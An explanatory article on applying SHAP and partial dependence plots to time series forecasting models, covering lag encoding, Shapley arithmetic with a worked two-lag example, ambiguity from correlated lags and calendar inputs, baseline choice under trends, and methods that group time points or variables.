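# SHAP and partial dependence plots for time series forecasting models

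## How forecasters use past values, and what SHAP and partial dependence compute

Time series forecasting predicts later values of a quantity, such as hourly electricity demand or a daily exchange rate, from its earlier values and other information available at the time. Many forecasters are large ensembles of decision trees or neural networks, and nobody can tell from their parameters why a particular forecast was high or low. SHAP (short for SHapley Additive exPlanations) and partial dependence plots are two common ways to investigate this by changing a model's inputs and recording how its output changes. SHAP divides a single prediction among the model's inputs. A partial dependence plot shows how the average prediction changes as one input varies over a range of values.

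SHAP and partial dependence came out of work on tables where each row is a separate case, such as a patient or a loan applicant, and each column is a different measurement. A forecasting model's inputs are mostly values of one quantity recorded at neighbouring times, which affects what the two tools compute.

### From a series to a set of inputs

To train a forecaster, the user cuts the series into overlapping pieces, each starting one step after the previous one. Each piece contains an input window, which is the stretch of past steps the model receives, and the steps that come next. With an input window of two steps and a forecast of one, the series 5, 3, 4, 6, 7 yields three training examples: 5 and 3 with the answer 4, 3 and 4 with the answer 6, and 4 and 6 with the answer 7. A past value used as an input is called a lag, and its number is how many steps it comes before the first value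 the model forecasts. The observation 4 is therefore the answer in the first example, lag 1 in the second and lag 2 in the third.

With several series, the window becomes a grid, with one cell for each variable at each time step. *TempShap* (Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues, 2026) describes the general case, in which a model takes T past steps of M variables and predicts H future steps. The H future steps are the forecast horizon, and each one is a horizon step. In the paper's weather data from Jena, the model takes 24 hours of 14 variables and predicts the next 24 hours of temperature, so each forecast uses 336 input values.

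Input series other than the target are covariates, and they differ in how far into the future they reach. Lim, Arık and colleagues (2019), in *Temporal Fusion Transformers for Interpretable Multi-horizon Time Series Forecasting*, put the whole scheme into one equation, which reads as follows without their index for quantiles:

$$\hat y_{t+\tau} = f\bigl(\tau,\; y_{t-k:t},\; z_{t-k:t},\; x_{t-k:t+\tau},\; s\bigr)$$

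Here $t$ is the time of the forecast, $\tau$ is the horizon step, and $k$ is how far back the input window goes. The target's past values are $y$. The covariates in $z$, such as the number of customers who walked into a shop, are known only once they happen, so their range stops at $t$. The covariates in $x$, such as holiday dates, are known in advance, so their range extends to $t+\tau$. The model therefore receives holiday dates for both the past days in the window and the days in the forecast. Static inputs $s$, such as the shop's location, do not change over time.

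The number of input columns a covariate takes up depends on how the user encodes it. *On the Encoding of Calendar Features in Covariate-Informed Time Series Foundation Models* (Kreusel, Beichter and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of encoding the hour, the weekday and a holiday flag. Plain numbering takes 3 columns, sine and cosine pairs take 5, and a separate yes-or-no column for every hour and weekday takes 32. These encodings carry the same calendar information, but a method that assigns credit to each column would assign it to 3 columns with the first encoding and 32 with the last.

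Models can forecast several steps ahead in two ways. In recursive forecasting, which Lim and colleagues call the iterated approach, the model predicts one step, and the user feeds that prediction back in as lag 1 to get the next. Lim and colleagues point out that this works easily only when the future values of all the other inputs are available. In direct forecasting, the model predicts all horizon steps from the original window.

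### A table of lags and a sequence

A decision tree splits its data on one column at a time. XGBoost, a widely used program that builds many such trees one after another, handles lag 1 and lag 2 like any other columns, and reordering the columns would make no real difference. The model gets information about time only through the lags that the user has put into the table.

Neural networks for sequences read past values as a series of time steps. Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretation of Time-Series Deep Models*, give the basic recurrent network as $h_t = \sigma(W^{In}x_t + W^{Rec}h_{t-1} + b)$. The hidden state $h_t$ combines the current input with the previous state, so an old value reaches the forecast only through every later update. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) adds gates to this design that control what the state retains. Transformers compare all steps of the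 window with one another. This comparison by itself ignores order, so designers add information about each step's position.

The format affects attributions, the numbers that credit each input with part of a forecast. In *ML-IAM v1.0*, Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained three models to imitate the large simulations that project energy use and emissions to 2100. Their XGBoost model received the current scenario inputs and the two preceding values of the output, and forecast recursively. Their LSTM received the scenario inputs of three consecutive steps, and their Temporal Fusion Transformer, a network designed by Lim and colleagues, forecast twelve steps in one pass. The three were about equally accurate, with R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.975, 0.971 and 0.985. Yet for carbon dioxide emissions, SHAP ranked lagged emissions first in the XGBoost model and the carbon price first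 in both neural networks.

Shin and colleagues gave the networks no past outputs, which an ordinary neural forecaster would have had, so lagged emissions could not appear in the networks' rankings. They therefore attribute the lag's high rank to the recursive set-up. Among the scenario inputs, the carbon price ranked highest in all three models. Anyone comparing attributions across forecasters needs to check first that the models had the same inputs.

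### The Shapley value

SHAP takes its arithmetic from cooperative game theory. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley asked how a group of players should share what they earn together when every subgroup could have earned something too. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, later described a player's share as "his expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". Let $N$ be the set of $n$ players, and let the payoff $v(S)$ be what the coalition $S$ earns alone. The Shapley value of player $j$ is

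$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The term in square brackets is what $j$ adds to the coalition $S$. If the players enter a room one by one in random order, the fraction in front is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ are inside when $j$ arrives. With two players, the formula gives player 1 the average of what player 1 earns by entering first and what player 1 adds by entering second.

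*Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers* (2025) lists four requirements that only this formula meets in full. The shares add up to the outcome (efficiency). Players who contribute identically receive the same share (symmetry), and a player who adds nothing to any coalition receives zero (dummy). When two games are added together, each player's share in the combined game is the sum of their shares in the two games (additivity).

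For a forecaster, the players are inputs or groups of inputs, and the payoff $v(S)$ is usually the forecast that results when the model has only the inputs in $S$. Efficiency then says

$$\sum_{j}\phi_j = v(N)-v(\varnothing)$$

so the attributions sum to the actual forecast minus a baseline, the forecast with every input withheld. Some works, among them *Explainable Load Forecasting with Covariate-Informed Time Series Foundation Models* (2026), define the payoff as the prediction minus the base value from the start. Subtracting a constant changes no attribution, since only differences between payoffs enter the formula.

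Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025), who describe the *shapr* package for R and Python, fitted a linear model with two lags to observed daily temperatures and used the sample mean, 15.3 degrees, as the baseline. For one winter forecast, lag 1 received an attribution of −5.98 and lag 2 received −4.67, which brings the forecast to 4.65 degrees. They also mention the last observed value as a possible baseline. The attributions would then explain why the forecast differs from the latest temperature rather than from the mean.

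García-García, Hidalgo and Sandubete (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Economic Time Series*, value efficiency because it leaves no unexplained remainder. If a model forecasts inflation two points above its historical mean, the attributions account for both points. But this is weaker evidence for the attributions than it may look, because they also sum exactly when the payoff function is badly chosen. Along any single order of entry, the changes in payoff add up to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$, whatever the payoffs in between.

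### What SHAP adds to Shapley's idea

In game theory, the payoff of every coalition is given. Most forecasters need a fixed number of inputs and cannot run with some of them missing, so $v(S)$, the payoff for a subset $S$ of the inputs, has no obvious definition and one must be chosen. An older approach, Shapley regression values, trained a new model for every subset of inputs. In 2010, Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko proposed using Shapley values to explain the predictions of a single model. The idea spread widely after *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP.

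Lundberg and Lee began by treating an explanation as a small model in its own right,

$$g(z') = \phi_0 + \sum_{j}\phi_j z'_j$$

where $z'_j$ is 1 if input $j$ is present and 0 if it is absent. Six existing explanation methods turned out to have this form. Lundberg and Lee then showed that only one choice of the $\phi_j$ meets three conditions. The explanation must reproduce the model's output for the case at hand (local accuracy, which is efficiency under another name). Absent inputs must get zero. And if a model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its attribution must not fall. That one choice is the Shapley value.

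The theorem assumes that the payoffs are already fixed. Lundberg and Lee set the payoff $v(S)$ to the model's expected output given the values of the inputs in $S$. This requires a rule, called an imputation, for filling in the other inputs. Their practical methods mostly draw the other inputs independently of those in $S$, which gives what Jullum and colleagues call marginal Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee's definition gives conditional Shapley values instead.

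SHAP also provides ways to estimate Shapley values without running every coalition. With 336 cells there are $2^{336}$ coalitions, far too many to run. Lundberg and Lee showed that the Shapley values are also the solution of a weighted linear regression, which a user can fit to a sample of coalitions (Kernel SHAP). Faster versions exist for some kinds of model, including trees and neural networks. Because the results are estimates, some researchers call them "SHAP values" and use "Shapley values" only for the exact quantities.

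### Partial dependence and the curves inside it

Partial dependence goes back to the statistician Jerome Friedman in 2001. The user picks an input $j$ and a value $a$, writes $a$ into that input in every row of the data, leaves the other inputs as observed, and averages the model's outputs. In the notation of Claes, Geurts and Huynh-Thu (2026), in *Steering Neural Network Training through Interpretable Constraints Based on Partial Dependence*, slightly simplified, this is

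$$PD_j(a)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} f\bigl(a,\,x^{(i)}_{-j}\bigr)$$

where $m$ is the number of rows, which for a forecaster means input windows, and $x^{(i)}_{-j}$ stands for all the inputs of window $i$ except $j$. Repeating the calculation over a range of values for $a$ gives the plot.

Each term of the sum, plotted across the same range, gives a curve that shows how the forecast for one window would respond to the input. This is usually called an individual conditional expectation curve. The partial dependence plot is the average of these curves and can hide what they have in common. Claes and colleagues work out two cases. If the input's effect simply adds to the effects of the others, the individual curves are parallel and the average has the same shape. If the effect multiplies a function of the other inputs, the average is the input's own effect times the mean of that function. When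 that mean is zero, the plot is flat, even though the forecast for nearly every window responds to the input.

A SHAP value describes one forecast and depends on that forecast's input values, whereas a partial dependence curve describes the model over a whole dataset, including at values that do not appear in that forecast's input window.

### The two-lag example

A forecaster small enough to check by hand makes the difference concrete. It predicts the next value of a series as

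forecast = 0.6 × latest value + 0.3 × previous value

The series has mean 0 and variance 1, and each value equals the forecast from this rule plus a random shock that no forecaster could predict. Multiplying both sides of the rule by the latest value and averaging gives $\rho = 0.6 + 0.3\rho$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between neighbouring values. Hence $\rho = 0.6/0.7 = 6/7$, or about 0.86. If the latest value is 1 and the previous value was 2, the forecast is 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.2.

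The simplest imputation replaces a withheld lag by its mean, here 0. Two players make four coalitions:

| Lags kept | Latest value used | Previous value used | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Latest only | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Previous only | 0 | 2 | 0.6 |
| Both | 1 | 2 | 1.2 |

The latest value adds 0.6 − 0 = 0.6 if it enters first and 1.2 − 0.6 = 0.6 if it enters second, so its attribution, the average of the two, is 0.6. The same calculation gives the previous value an attribution of 0.6. The two attributions add up to 1.2, which is the forecast minus the baseline of 0.

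For any linear forecaster, each lag's Shapley value is its coefficient times the lag's deviation from its background mean. Naviglio and Lillo (2026) state this rule in *Explainable Deep Learning for Price-Trade Dynamics* for a linear model of stock returns and trading volumes. In the two-lag example, the rule gives 0.6 × (1 − 0) for the latest value and 0.3 × (2 − 0) for the previous one. Both equal 0.6 because the latest value has twice the coefficient but half the deviation. If the latest value were 0, its attribution would also be 0, even with the same model. Naviglio and Lillo use the rule as a baseline for a neural network trained on the same kind of data, since any departure from a straight line in the network's SHAP values points to something the linear model misses.

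Partial dependence sets the latest value to $a$ in every window and averages the forecasts. Each forecast is $0.6a$ plus 0.3 times that window's previous value. The second term averages to 0, so the plot is the line $0.6a$. The curves for individual windows are parallel to this line, and the one for the window in question is $0.6a + 0.6$, which passes through the actual forecast of 1.2 at $a = 1$. The partial dependence plot for the previous value is a line with slope 0.3.

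The latest value's attribution and slope are both 0.6 only because the latest value is 1. The attribution is in the forecast's units, while the slope is the change in the forecast per unit of input. In a linear model, the attribution equals the height of the partial dependence line at the observed value, measured from the average forecast. For the previous value, that height is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6.

### Choices that a forecaster forces on the user

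The example treated each lag as a separate player, and these numbers depend on that choice. If the whole history of the series had been a single player, it would have received 1.2, and the user would have learned nothing about timing. But García-García and colleagues object that with twelve lags of each of several economic series, separate players multiply the computation and fragment the explanation. As a compromise, Kreusel and colleagues split the target's past into four blocks, made each block and each covariate a player, and reported the sum of the four blocks' values.

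The example also filled gaps with the mean, so in one of its four coalitions the series fell from 2 to 0 in a single step. This hardly ever happens in a series whose neighbouring values have a correlation of 6/7. Other imputation methods use past data or the inputs that were kept, and they can give different attributions for the same forecast. Time series foundation models, which are recent networks pretrained on large collections of series, partly avoid the problem. They accept histories of any length and any set of covariates, so Kreusel and colleagues could leave out the withheld groups instead of filling them in.

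The payoff was the forecast one step ahead. A model that forecasts 24 steps has 24 such payoffs, each with its own attributions. The payoff can also be something other than the forecast. In *TempShap*, Zhao and colleagues divide the reduction in squared error among the inputs. This can be done only once the true value is known, and an input that made the forecast worse can receive negative credit.

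The Shapley formula averages over every order in which the inputs could enter, including orders that put today's value before yesterday's. In the two-lag example with mean replacement, the order made no difference because each lag added 0.6 whether or not the other was present. Order matters when the model combines its inputs non-additively or when the imputation uses one lag to fill in another. In those cases, a user who believes that earlier values cause later ones may prefer to average only over orders that run forward in time.

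## Why correlated lags and calendar inputs make attributions ambiguous

The attributions in the two-lag example came from the model's coefficients, 0.6 for the latest value and 0.3 for the previous one. Those coefficients fit the series best, but others fit it nearly as well, because neighbouring values with a correlation of 6/7 carry much the same information. Swapping the coefficients gives the forecaster 0.3 × latest value + 0.6 × previous value. Its forecasts differ from the original ones by 0.3 × (latest value − previous value), apart from the sign. The difference between two values with variance 1 and correlation 6/7 has variance 2 × (1 − 6/7) = 2/7, so the root-mean-square gap between the two forecasts is

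$$\sqrt{0.3^2\times\tfrac{2}{7}}\approx 0.16$$

standard deviations of the series.

The swapped forecaster is also only slightly less accurate. The original forecaster's errors are the random shocks, which have a variance of 0.241. Past values do not predict the shocks, so the swapped forecaster's error variance is 0.241 plus the variance of the gap between the two forecasts, 0.026. The total is 0.267, about 11% higher. Yet for the window with latest value 1 and previous value 2, the attributions to those two values change from 0.6 and 0.6 to 0.3 and 1.2.

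A forecaster can even drop the previous value and use 0.9 × latest value. This rule also differs from the original by 0.3 × (latest value − previous value), so it has the same error variance as the swapped rule. The table compares the three rules, with the attribution for the latest value listed first in each pair.

| Forecaster | Error variance | Forecast for latest 1, previous 2 | Attributions | Forecast for latest 1.5, previous 1.5 | Attributions |
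|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 × latest + 0.3 × previous | 0.241 | 1.2 | 0.6, 0.6 | 1.35 | 0.90, 0.45 |
| 0.3 × latest + 0.6 × previous | 0.267 | 1.5 | 0.3, 1.2 | 1.35 | 0.45, 0.90 |
| 0.9 × latest | 0.267 | 0.9 | 0.9, 0 | 1.35 | 1.35, 0 |

When the latest value is 1 and the previous value is 2, the series has just made an unusually large move, and the three models' forecasts differ. When both values are 1.5, all three models forecast 1.35, but their attributions still differ.

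Moving 0.3 from one lag's coefficient to the other's adds 0.026 to the error variance. Raising both coefficients by 0.3 would add 0.09 × 2 × (1 + 6/7) = 0.334, thirteen times as much. The data therefore determine the sum of the two coefficients much more precisely than how it divides between them. With 50 observations, the usual large-sample formula implies that about one fit in eight would give the larger coefficient to the wrong lag.

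All these figures use mean replacement. *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) explains, for a linear model with Gaussian inputs, that when inputs are correlated, conditioning on one changes the expected values of the others. The choice of imputation is therefore another source of ambiguity, even for a single fixed model.

### Near-ties between real forecasters

Aaron Fisher, Cynthia Rudin and Francesca Dominici formally defined such near-ties in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018). Their Rashomon set contains every model in a class whose expected loss is at most a chosen amount $\epsilon$ above that of a reference model. With the best two-lag forecaster as the reference and $\epsilon$ = 0.026, the set contains all three models in the table.

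Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026), in *Same Error, Different Function*, forecast the next day's volatility of S&P 500 stocks from 100 daily lags. Ordinary least squares spread its coefficients over the whole window. LASSO, a regression method that penalises large coefficients, kept only some of the lags and set the other coefficients to zero. The two models had nearly the same squared error, 0.5751 of the target's variance for ordinary least squares and 0.5771 for LASSO. Marginal Shapley values give no credit to a lag with a zero coefficient, so the attributions for the two models would differ greatly on how far back the useful information lies.

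Cortesi and colleagues found similar differences between neural networks with the same architecture. They trained LSTMs with two optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a network's parameters during training, and repeated each fit 13 times. With the optimizer Adam, SHAP concentrated credit on recent days. With Muon, a pronounced band of credit appeared in the middle of the window. The average errors were nearly equal, at 0.5769 and 0.5783. Estimation error may explain some of the variation in these profiles, since each LSTM profile was computed with Kernel SHAP on only 150 observations. Cortesi and colleagues also caution that their checks do not establish a unique explanation when the lags are correlated.

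Models with nearly equal errors can also make different forecasts. *Temporal Predictive Multiplicity* (Albini, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 neural architectures on 11 public datasets and found that near-optimal models often predicted changes in opposite directions. The swapped and one-lag forecasters in the table have identical error variances, but from a latest value of 1, the swapped forecaster predicts a rise to 1.5 and the one-lag forecaster predicts a fall to 0.9. An attribution therefore explains one model's forecast, which an equally accurate model might not have made.

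### Retraining the same model

Many organisations retrain their forecasters as new data arrive, so they may switch between near-tied models unintentionally. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that when such models order two inputs differently, no ranking can be faithful (match each model's own attributions), stable (stay the same after retraining) and complete (put every pair of inputs in order). Suppose lag 3 has a larger attribution than lag 4 in one good model and a smaller one in another. A complete ranking must put one lag first, and a stable ranking must keep that order for both models, so it is unfaithful to one of the models.

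The proof is short because it assumes that models disagree. Caraker and colleagues measured how often trained models do disagree, using simulated series in which each value depends on the one before. They computed rolling statistics from five of these series and trained 50 XGBoost models. One series had a correlation of 0.996 with its five-step rolling mean, and 50.8% of model pairs ranked the two in opposite orders, which is about the highest rate possible with 50 models.

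Only 8 of the 30 pairs of inputs from the same series changed order in more than 10% of model pairs. On average, inputs from the same series changed order less often than inputs from different series. High correlation makes a ranking unstable only if the inputs are also about equally useful. In a separate test where the inputs' true effects differed, the ranking never flipped, even at a correlation of 0.95. The latest value of a series is often much more informative than earlier values, so it may reliably rank first while the order of lags 8, 9 and 10 is close to arbitrary.

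*First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) describes a further source of instability in boosted trees. Each new tree fits the errors left by the earlier ones. If the first tree splits on lag 3, it removes part of the signal that lag 3 shares with lag 4. What remains tends to favour lag 3 slightly, so later trees split on it again, and an almost arbitrary first choice grows into a large difference in SHAP credit. Adding trees makes this worse. At a correlation of 0.9, rankings from repeated runs of a single model with about 15,000 trees agreed less closely (0.938, where 1 is perfect agreement) than those from an ordinary tuned model (0.958).

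Averaging SHAP values over independently trained models raised the agreement to about 0.977, because the arbitrary choices partly cancelled. Likewise, in the two-lag example, the average of (0.3, 1.2) and (0.9, 0) is (0.6, 0.6), which matches the attributions of the best forecaster, but neither of the averaged models divides its forecast that way. The average describes what good models tend to use, so a user who has to explain a forecast already issued still needs the attributions of the model that issued it.

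### Grouping, deleting and shuffling lags

If the data determine the total weight on a set of lags better than how that weight is split among them, attributions for whole groups of lags should be more stable than those for individual lags. *Collinearity-aware Explainability for Time-series Forecasting* (Pizarroso Gonzalo, 2026) tested this on synthetic series whose true drivers were known. The models were a random forest (an average of many separately grown trees), an LSTM and an Informer, which is a Transformer for long sequences. Small refits changed the SHAP rankings of individual lags. Grouping the lags into blocks made the rankings more stable, and for the tree models it raised the rank correlation between refits by up to 0.23. The university repository restricts access to the full text, and the public abstract gives neither the number of lags nor the correlation before grouping, so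 it is hard to judge how stable the grouped rankings became.

Pizarroso Gonzalo also deleted inputs. Removing a handful of the top-ranked lags hardly changed AUROC, a measure of how well a model's scores separate two outcomes. Removing all the lags of a true driver caused a large loss. The two-lag example shows why, if the user refits the forecaster after each deletion:

| Lags available | Best forecaster | Error variance |
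|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.6 × latest + 0.3 × previous | 0.241 |
| Latest only | 0.857 × latest | 0.265 |
| Previous only | 0.814 × previous | 0.337 |
| Neither | 0 | 1 |

Deleting the previous value worsens performance by 0.024 and deleting the latest worsens it by 0.096, but deleting both worsens it by 0.759. Someone who deleted one lag at a time and added up the losses would conclude that the past hardly matters. A high attribution therefore does not mean that a lag is irreplaceable. *TempShap* similarly warns that Shapley rankings are not in general the best guide to which inputs to delete one after another.

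To compute permutation importance, the user shuffles one input across the dataset without retraining the model. Shuffling the latest value in the two-lag example adds 2 × 0.6² = 0.72 to the error variance, more than seven times the increase from deleting it and refitting. Part of the gap is because the fixed model cannot shift its weight to the other lag. Shuffling also pairs latest values with previous values that they would rarely follow.

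García-García and colleagues object that simple permutation destroys a series' autocorrelation, the correlation between its values at different times. Blocked permutation moves whole stretches of consecutive values. In Pizarroso Gonzalo's benchmark, it gave more conservative estimates of how much the models relied on each input, and with seasonal data it could change which driver ranked first. Blocks keep each shuffled column in a realistic order, but shuffling only the column of latest values still pairs its entries with the wrong previous values. Moving a group of lags together keeps them consistent with one another.

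### Inputs computed from other inputs

Users often add input columns calculated from existing ones. Ahmed and Güneyli (2025), in *MMWSTM-ADRAN+*, forecast Baghdad's daily maximum temperature from inputs that included 7-day and 30-day rolling means, first differences (today's value minus yesterday's), departures from the normal value for the date, and sine and cosine pairs for the month. Partly to avoid redundancy, they kept only the 30 or so calculated inputs that correlated most strongly with the maximum temperature. But inputs that all correlate strongly with the same target tend to correlate with one another.

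Calculated inputs can change attributions without changing a single forecast. The two-lag forecaster can be written with the latest change in place of the previous value:

$$0.6\,L+0.3\,P = 0.9\,L-0.3\,(L-P)$$

Here $L$ is the latest value and $P$ the previous one. In the window with $L=1$ and $P=2$, the change is $L-P=-1$. The latest value now receives 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and the change receives −0.3 × (−1) = 0.3. Before, the two lags received 0.6 each. The forecast is still 1.2.

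If the table contains all three columns, the attributions have no fixed values. Let $D$ be the column for the change. In every real window $D - L + P = 0$, so adding any multiple $c$ of this expression leaves every forecast as it was:

$$0.6\,L+0.3\,P+c\,(D-L+P)$$

The attributions for $L$, $P$ and $D$ in this window are $0.6-c$, $0.6+2c$ and $-c$. They are 0.3, 1.2 and −0.3 when $c=0.3$, and −9.4, 20.6 and −10 when $c=10$. Each set adds up to 1.2, and real data cannot show which one is right, because the models differ only on inputs that cannot occur. In practice, the training method determines $c$, for example by penalising large coefficients.

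SHAP with mean replacement uses such impossible inputs. When it withholds the change and keeps the two lags, the model receives a latest value of 1, a previous value of 2 and a change of 0. Rolling means cause the same problem. If a user raises yesterday's temperature by ten degrees but leaves the 7-day mean unchanged, the inputs are consistent only if the other days were ten degrees colder in total.

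Calendar inputs encoded as sine and cosine pairs have the same problem. The pairs place the 24 hours on a circle, so that 23:00 and midnight are neighbours. Six in the morning has sine 1 and cosine 0. Replacing the sine with its average, 0, gives the point (0, 0), the centre of the circle, which corresponds to no hour. With a separate yes-or-no column for each hour, changing one column produces an input with either no hour or two. Treating all the columns that encode the hour as a single player avoids these mixtures, as long as the imputation supplies a real hour rather than the average of each column.

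### Calendar variables and seasonal lags

A calendar variable and a lag can carry the same information even when neither is calculated from the other. Suppose electricity demand at 8:00 equals a fixed morning level plus noise that is independent from day to day. One model learns this level from the hour of the day, so its error variance equals the noise variance. Another has no calendar inputs and averages demand at 8:00 over the past seven days, using lags 24, 48, …, 168. The noise in that average makes its error variance one seventh (about 14%) larger. Both models forecast the morning peak, but SHAP attributes it to the hour in the first model and to the seven lags in the second.

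The lags and the hour variable stop being interchangeable when the daily pattern changes. If people begin to start work later, the lags pick up the new pattern within a week, while the hour variable keeps the old one until someone retrains the model. After a public holiday, the hour variable is more reliable because the lags include the holiday's low demand. A model with both kinds of input can divide the weight between them in many ways with little effect on its accuracy on ordinary days. The division matters most on days that are rare in the training data, so average accuracy is a poor guide to whether the model has divided the weight well.

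Weather variables can also substitute for lags and calendar inputs, because temperature follows the calendar too. *A 6 or a 9?* (2025) describes a search over 100,000 sampled models of electricity demand with different sets of weather and time variables. The search counted models as good if their average percentage error met a threshold, such as 5% or 7%, then looked for the best representative of each cluster of similar explanations. If temperature has a small attribution in one good model, the month or a seasonal lag may be standing in for it.

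### Trends and the training average

Attributions are usually measured against an average over the training data. This baseline is sensible for a series that keeps returning to a stable mean, but if the series is growing, the average is a level it passed long ago.

Suppose demand rose steadily from 50 to 100 during training, so that each lag has a mean of about 75. Changing the second coefficient of the two-lag forecaster from 0.3 to 0.4 makes the weights add up to 1, which lets the forecaster carry the current level forward. With a latest value of 98 and a previous value of 101, it forecasts 99.2. The attributions depend heavily on the baseline:

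| Baseline | Latest value (98) | Previous value (101) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training average, 75 | +13.8 | +10.4 | +24.2 |
| Recent average, 100 | −1.2 | +0.4 | −0.8 |

Demand has just dipped, so the latest value lowers the forecast relative to the recent average. Relative to the training average, both lags raise the forecast by a large amount, as they would on almost any recent day. The +24.2 is calculated correctly, but nearly all of it reflects years of growth, which is unlikely to be what someone asking about today's forecast wants to know.

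Standardising the series does not remove the problem. *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers* points out that zero after standardisation is the series' mean, so a zero baseline explains only the difference from that mean. It also notes that if the baseline for a holiday variable is an ordinary day, the variable gets no attribution on ordinary days. If the baseline is instead the average, 3% of days are holidays, and a holiday lowers a linear model's forecast by 10, the variable gets an attribution of +0.3 on every ordinary day.

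Some models also receive a trend index, a column that counts time steps. At forecast time, the index is higher than any value in training. In a linear model, its attribution grows by the same amount at each step, regardless of how the series changes. In a decision tree, every future step falls on the same side of the last split, so the index's contribution stops changing. The index and the lags can also substitute for each other, because both follow the level of a growing series.

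Removing growth before fitting the model makes the training average a fairer baseline. *A 6 or a 9?* does this by dividing daily electricity consumption by a growth curve interpolated from yearly load. The attributions then explain departures from the curve, and the growth needs a separate explanation. An abrupt change of level is harder to handle. If a factory closes halfway through the training period, the average lies between the old and new levels, at a value the series may never have taken.

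## Whether time points, windows or whole variables receive the credit

Each player in a Shapley calculation receives a single number, so the choice of players limits how much detail the attributions can show. Suppose the latest value in the two-lag example is 1 and the previous value is −2. The forecast is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, which equals the baseline. The attributions are 0.6 and −0.6 if each lag is a player, but if the whole history is one player, its attribution is 0, the same as for a model that ignores the history.

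Dividing the input into smaller players separates such effects, but $n$ players form $2^n$ coalitions, and an exact calculation runs the model on all of them. The table shows how many coalitions this produces for the Jena weather model in *TempShap*, whose input window holds 24 hourly steps of 14 variables.

| Players | Number | Coalitions | What the attributions show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-hour windows of all variables | 6 | 64 | When, but not which variable |
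| Whole variables | 14 | 16,384 | Which variable, but not when |
| Single hours of all variables | 24 | About 17 million | The hour, but not which variable |
| Four-hour windows of each variable | 84 | About 2 × 10²⁵ | Which variable, and when to within four hours |
| Single cells | 336 | About 10¹⁰¹ | Which variable at which hour |

With more than about 20 players, users have to estimate the attributions from a sample of coalitions. Grouping time points into larger players, such as windows or whole variables, avoids this. It also makes the rankings more stable, as Pizarroso Gonzalo found after grouping lags.

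### Whole variables and time windows

*Vector SHAP Values for Machine Learning Time Series Forecasting* (Choi, Shin and Shin, 2024) treats all the lags of a variable as a single player. Choi, Shin and Shin applied the method to a model that predicts the volatility of KOSPI, the South Korean stock index, from the past volatility of indices in 16 countries. Each country gets one number, which shows how much its market contributed to the forecast, but not whether yesterday's volatility or last month's was responsible. In simulations, the method was much faster than standard SHAP, and the results differed little.

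*WindowSHAP*, by Nayebi, Tipirneni and colleagues, divides the input of clinical time series classifiers into windows along the time axis. When the method is applied to a forecaster, the window length should be chosen with the seasonal pattern in mind. If a daily sales model relies on the same weekday last week, a seven-day window will receive the credit, but the attribution will not show that it all comes from one day.

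### Events, cells and old history

*TimeSHAP* (Bento, Saleiro and colleagues, 2020) presents a method built for a recurrent network that detects when a fraudster has taken over a bank account. The network takes a sequence of events, such as logins and transfers, and scores the latest transaction. Some earlier uses of SHAP on recurrent networks changed only the latest event, so they gave it all the credit. The new method can withhold any event in the sequence, or withhold a feature, such as the customer's age, from every event at once. In the flagged sequences, the latest event accounted for only 41% of the score on average.

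The median sequence had about 139 events, too many to treat as separate players. Bento and colleagues therefore merge old events with a pruning procedure. It first splits the sequence into two players, the latest event and everything before it, and computes their Shapley values from the four possible coalitions. If the older part's attribution exceeds a chosen tolerance, the procedure moves the split back one event and recalculates. It stops when the attribution falls below the tolerance, and the older part becomes one player.

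In a test on 1,000 flagged sequences, a tolerance of 0.025 cut the median number of players to 14. The share of sequences short enough for an exact calculation rose from 10% to 58%. Pruning also made the estimates more stable. Over ten repeated runs, the standard deviation of the attributions fell from 1.71 times their mean to 0.98 times, which is still large.

The procedure suits fraud detection better than forecasting. A model of hourly electricity demand may rely heavily on lag 168, the same hour a week earlier. The older part then stays important until the split passes that lag, so 168 lags remain separate players. The procedure also checks only the older part's total contribution. If that part contains two lags that contribute 0.6 and −0.6, the total is 0 and the procedure merges them, although each matters.

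To assign credit to single cells, Bento and colleagues first find the most important events and features. Each cell where an important event meets an important feature is a player. The other cells of each important event form one player, as do the other cells of each important feature. The pruned history is another player, and the remaining cells form the last. In their illustration, a grid of 60 events and 10 features has two important events and three important features, which gives 6 + 2 + 3 + 2 = 13 players instead of 600. This shortcut relies on important cells belonging to important events and features, so it can miss a cell when the other cells of its event or feature cancel its effect.

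### Groups of variables over segments of time

Another common shortcut is to compute SHAP values for single inputs and add them up for each sensor or variable. Franco de la Peña, Perales Gómez and Fernández Maimó (2025) argue that adding them up afterwards may not capture how values depend on one another over time. Their method, *ShaTS*, groups the inputs before the calculation and assigns credit to each group. A group can be all readings at one moment, from one sensor, or from a set of sensors in the same industrial process. They designed ShaTS mainly to explain alarms from anomaly detectors, and tested it on data from a water treatment plant.

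*GroupSegment-SHAP* (Kim and Park, 2026) divides the input by variable and time together, and derives the groups from the data. It measures the dependence, linear or nonlinear, between each pair of variables and uses it to cluster them. Within each cluster, it looks for the time at which the distribution of values changes most. If the change is larger than random reshuffling would produce, the method cuts the window there and searches both parts again. SHAP then treats each cluster over each resulting segment as one player.

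Kim and Park tested the method on human activity recognition, heart signals, financial series and power-system forecasting. On synthetic data, the regions it identified overlapped with the planted patterns 24.4% better than those from the best competing method. On the power data, it ran about 3.4 times as fast as TimeSHAP.

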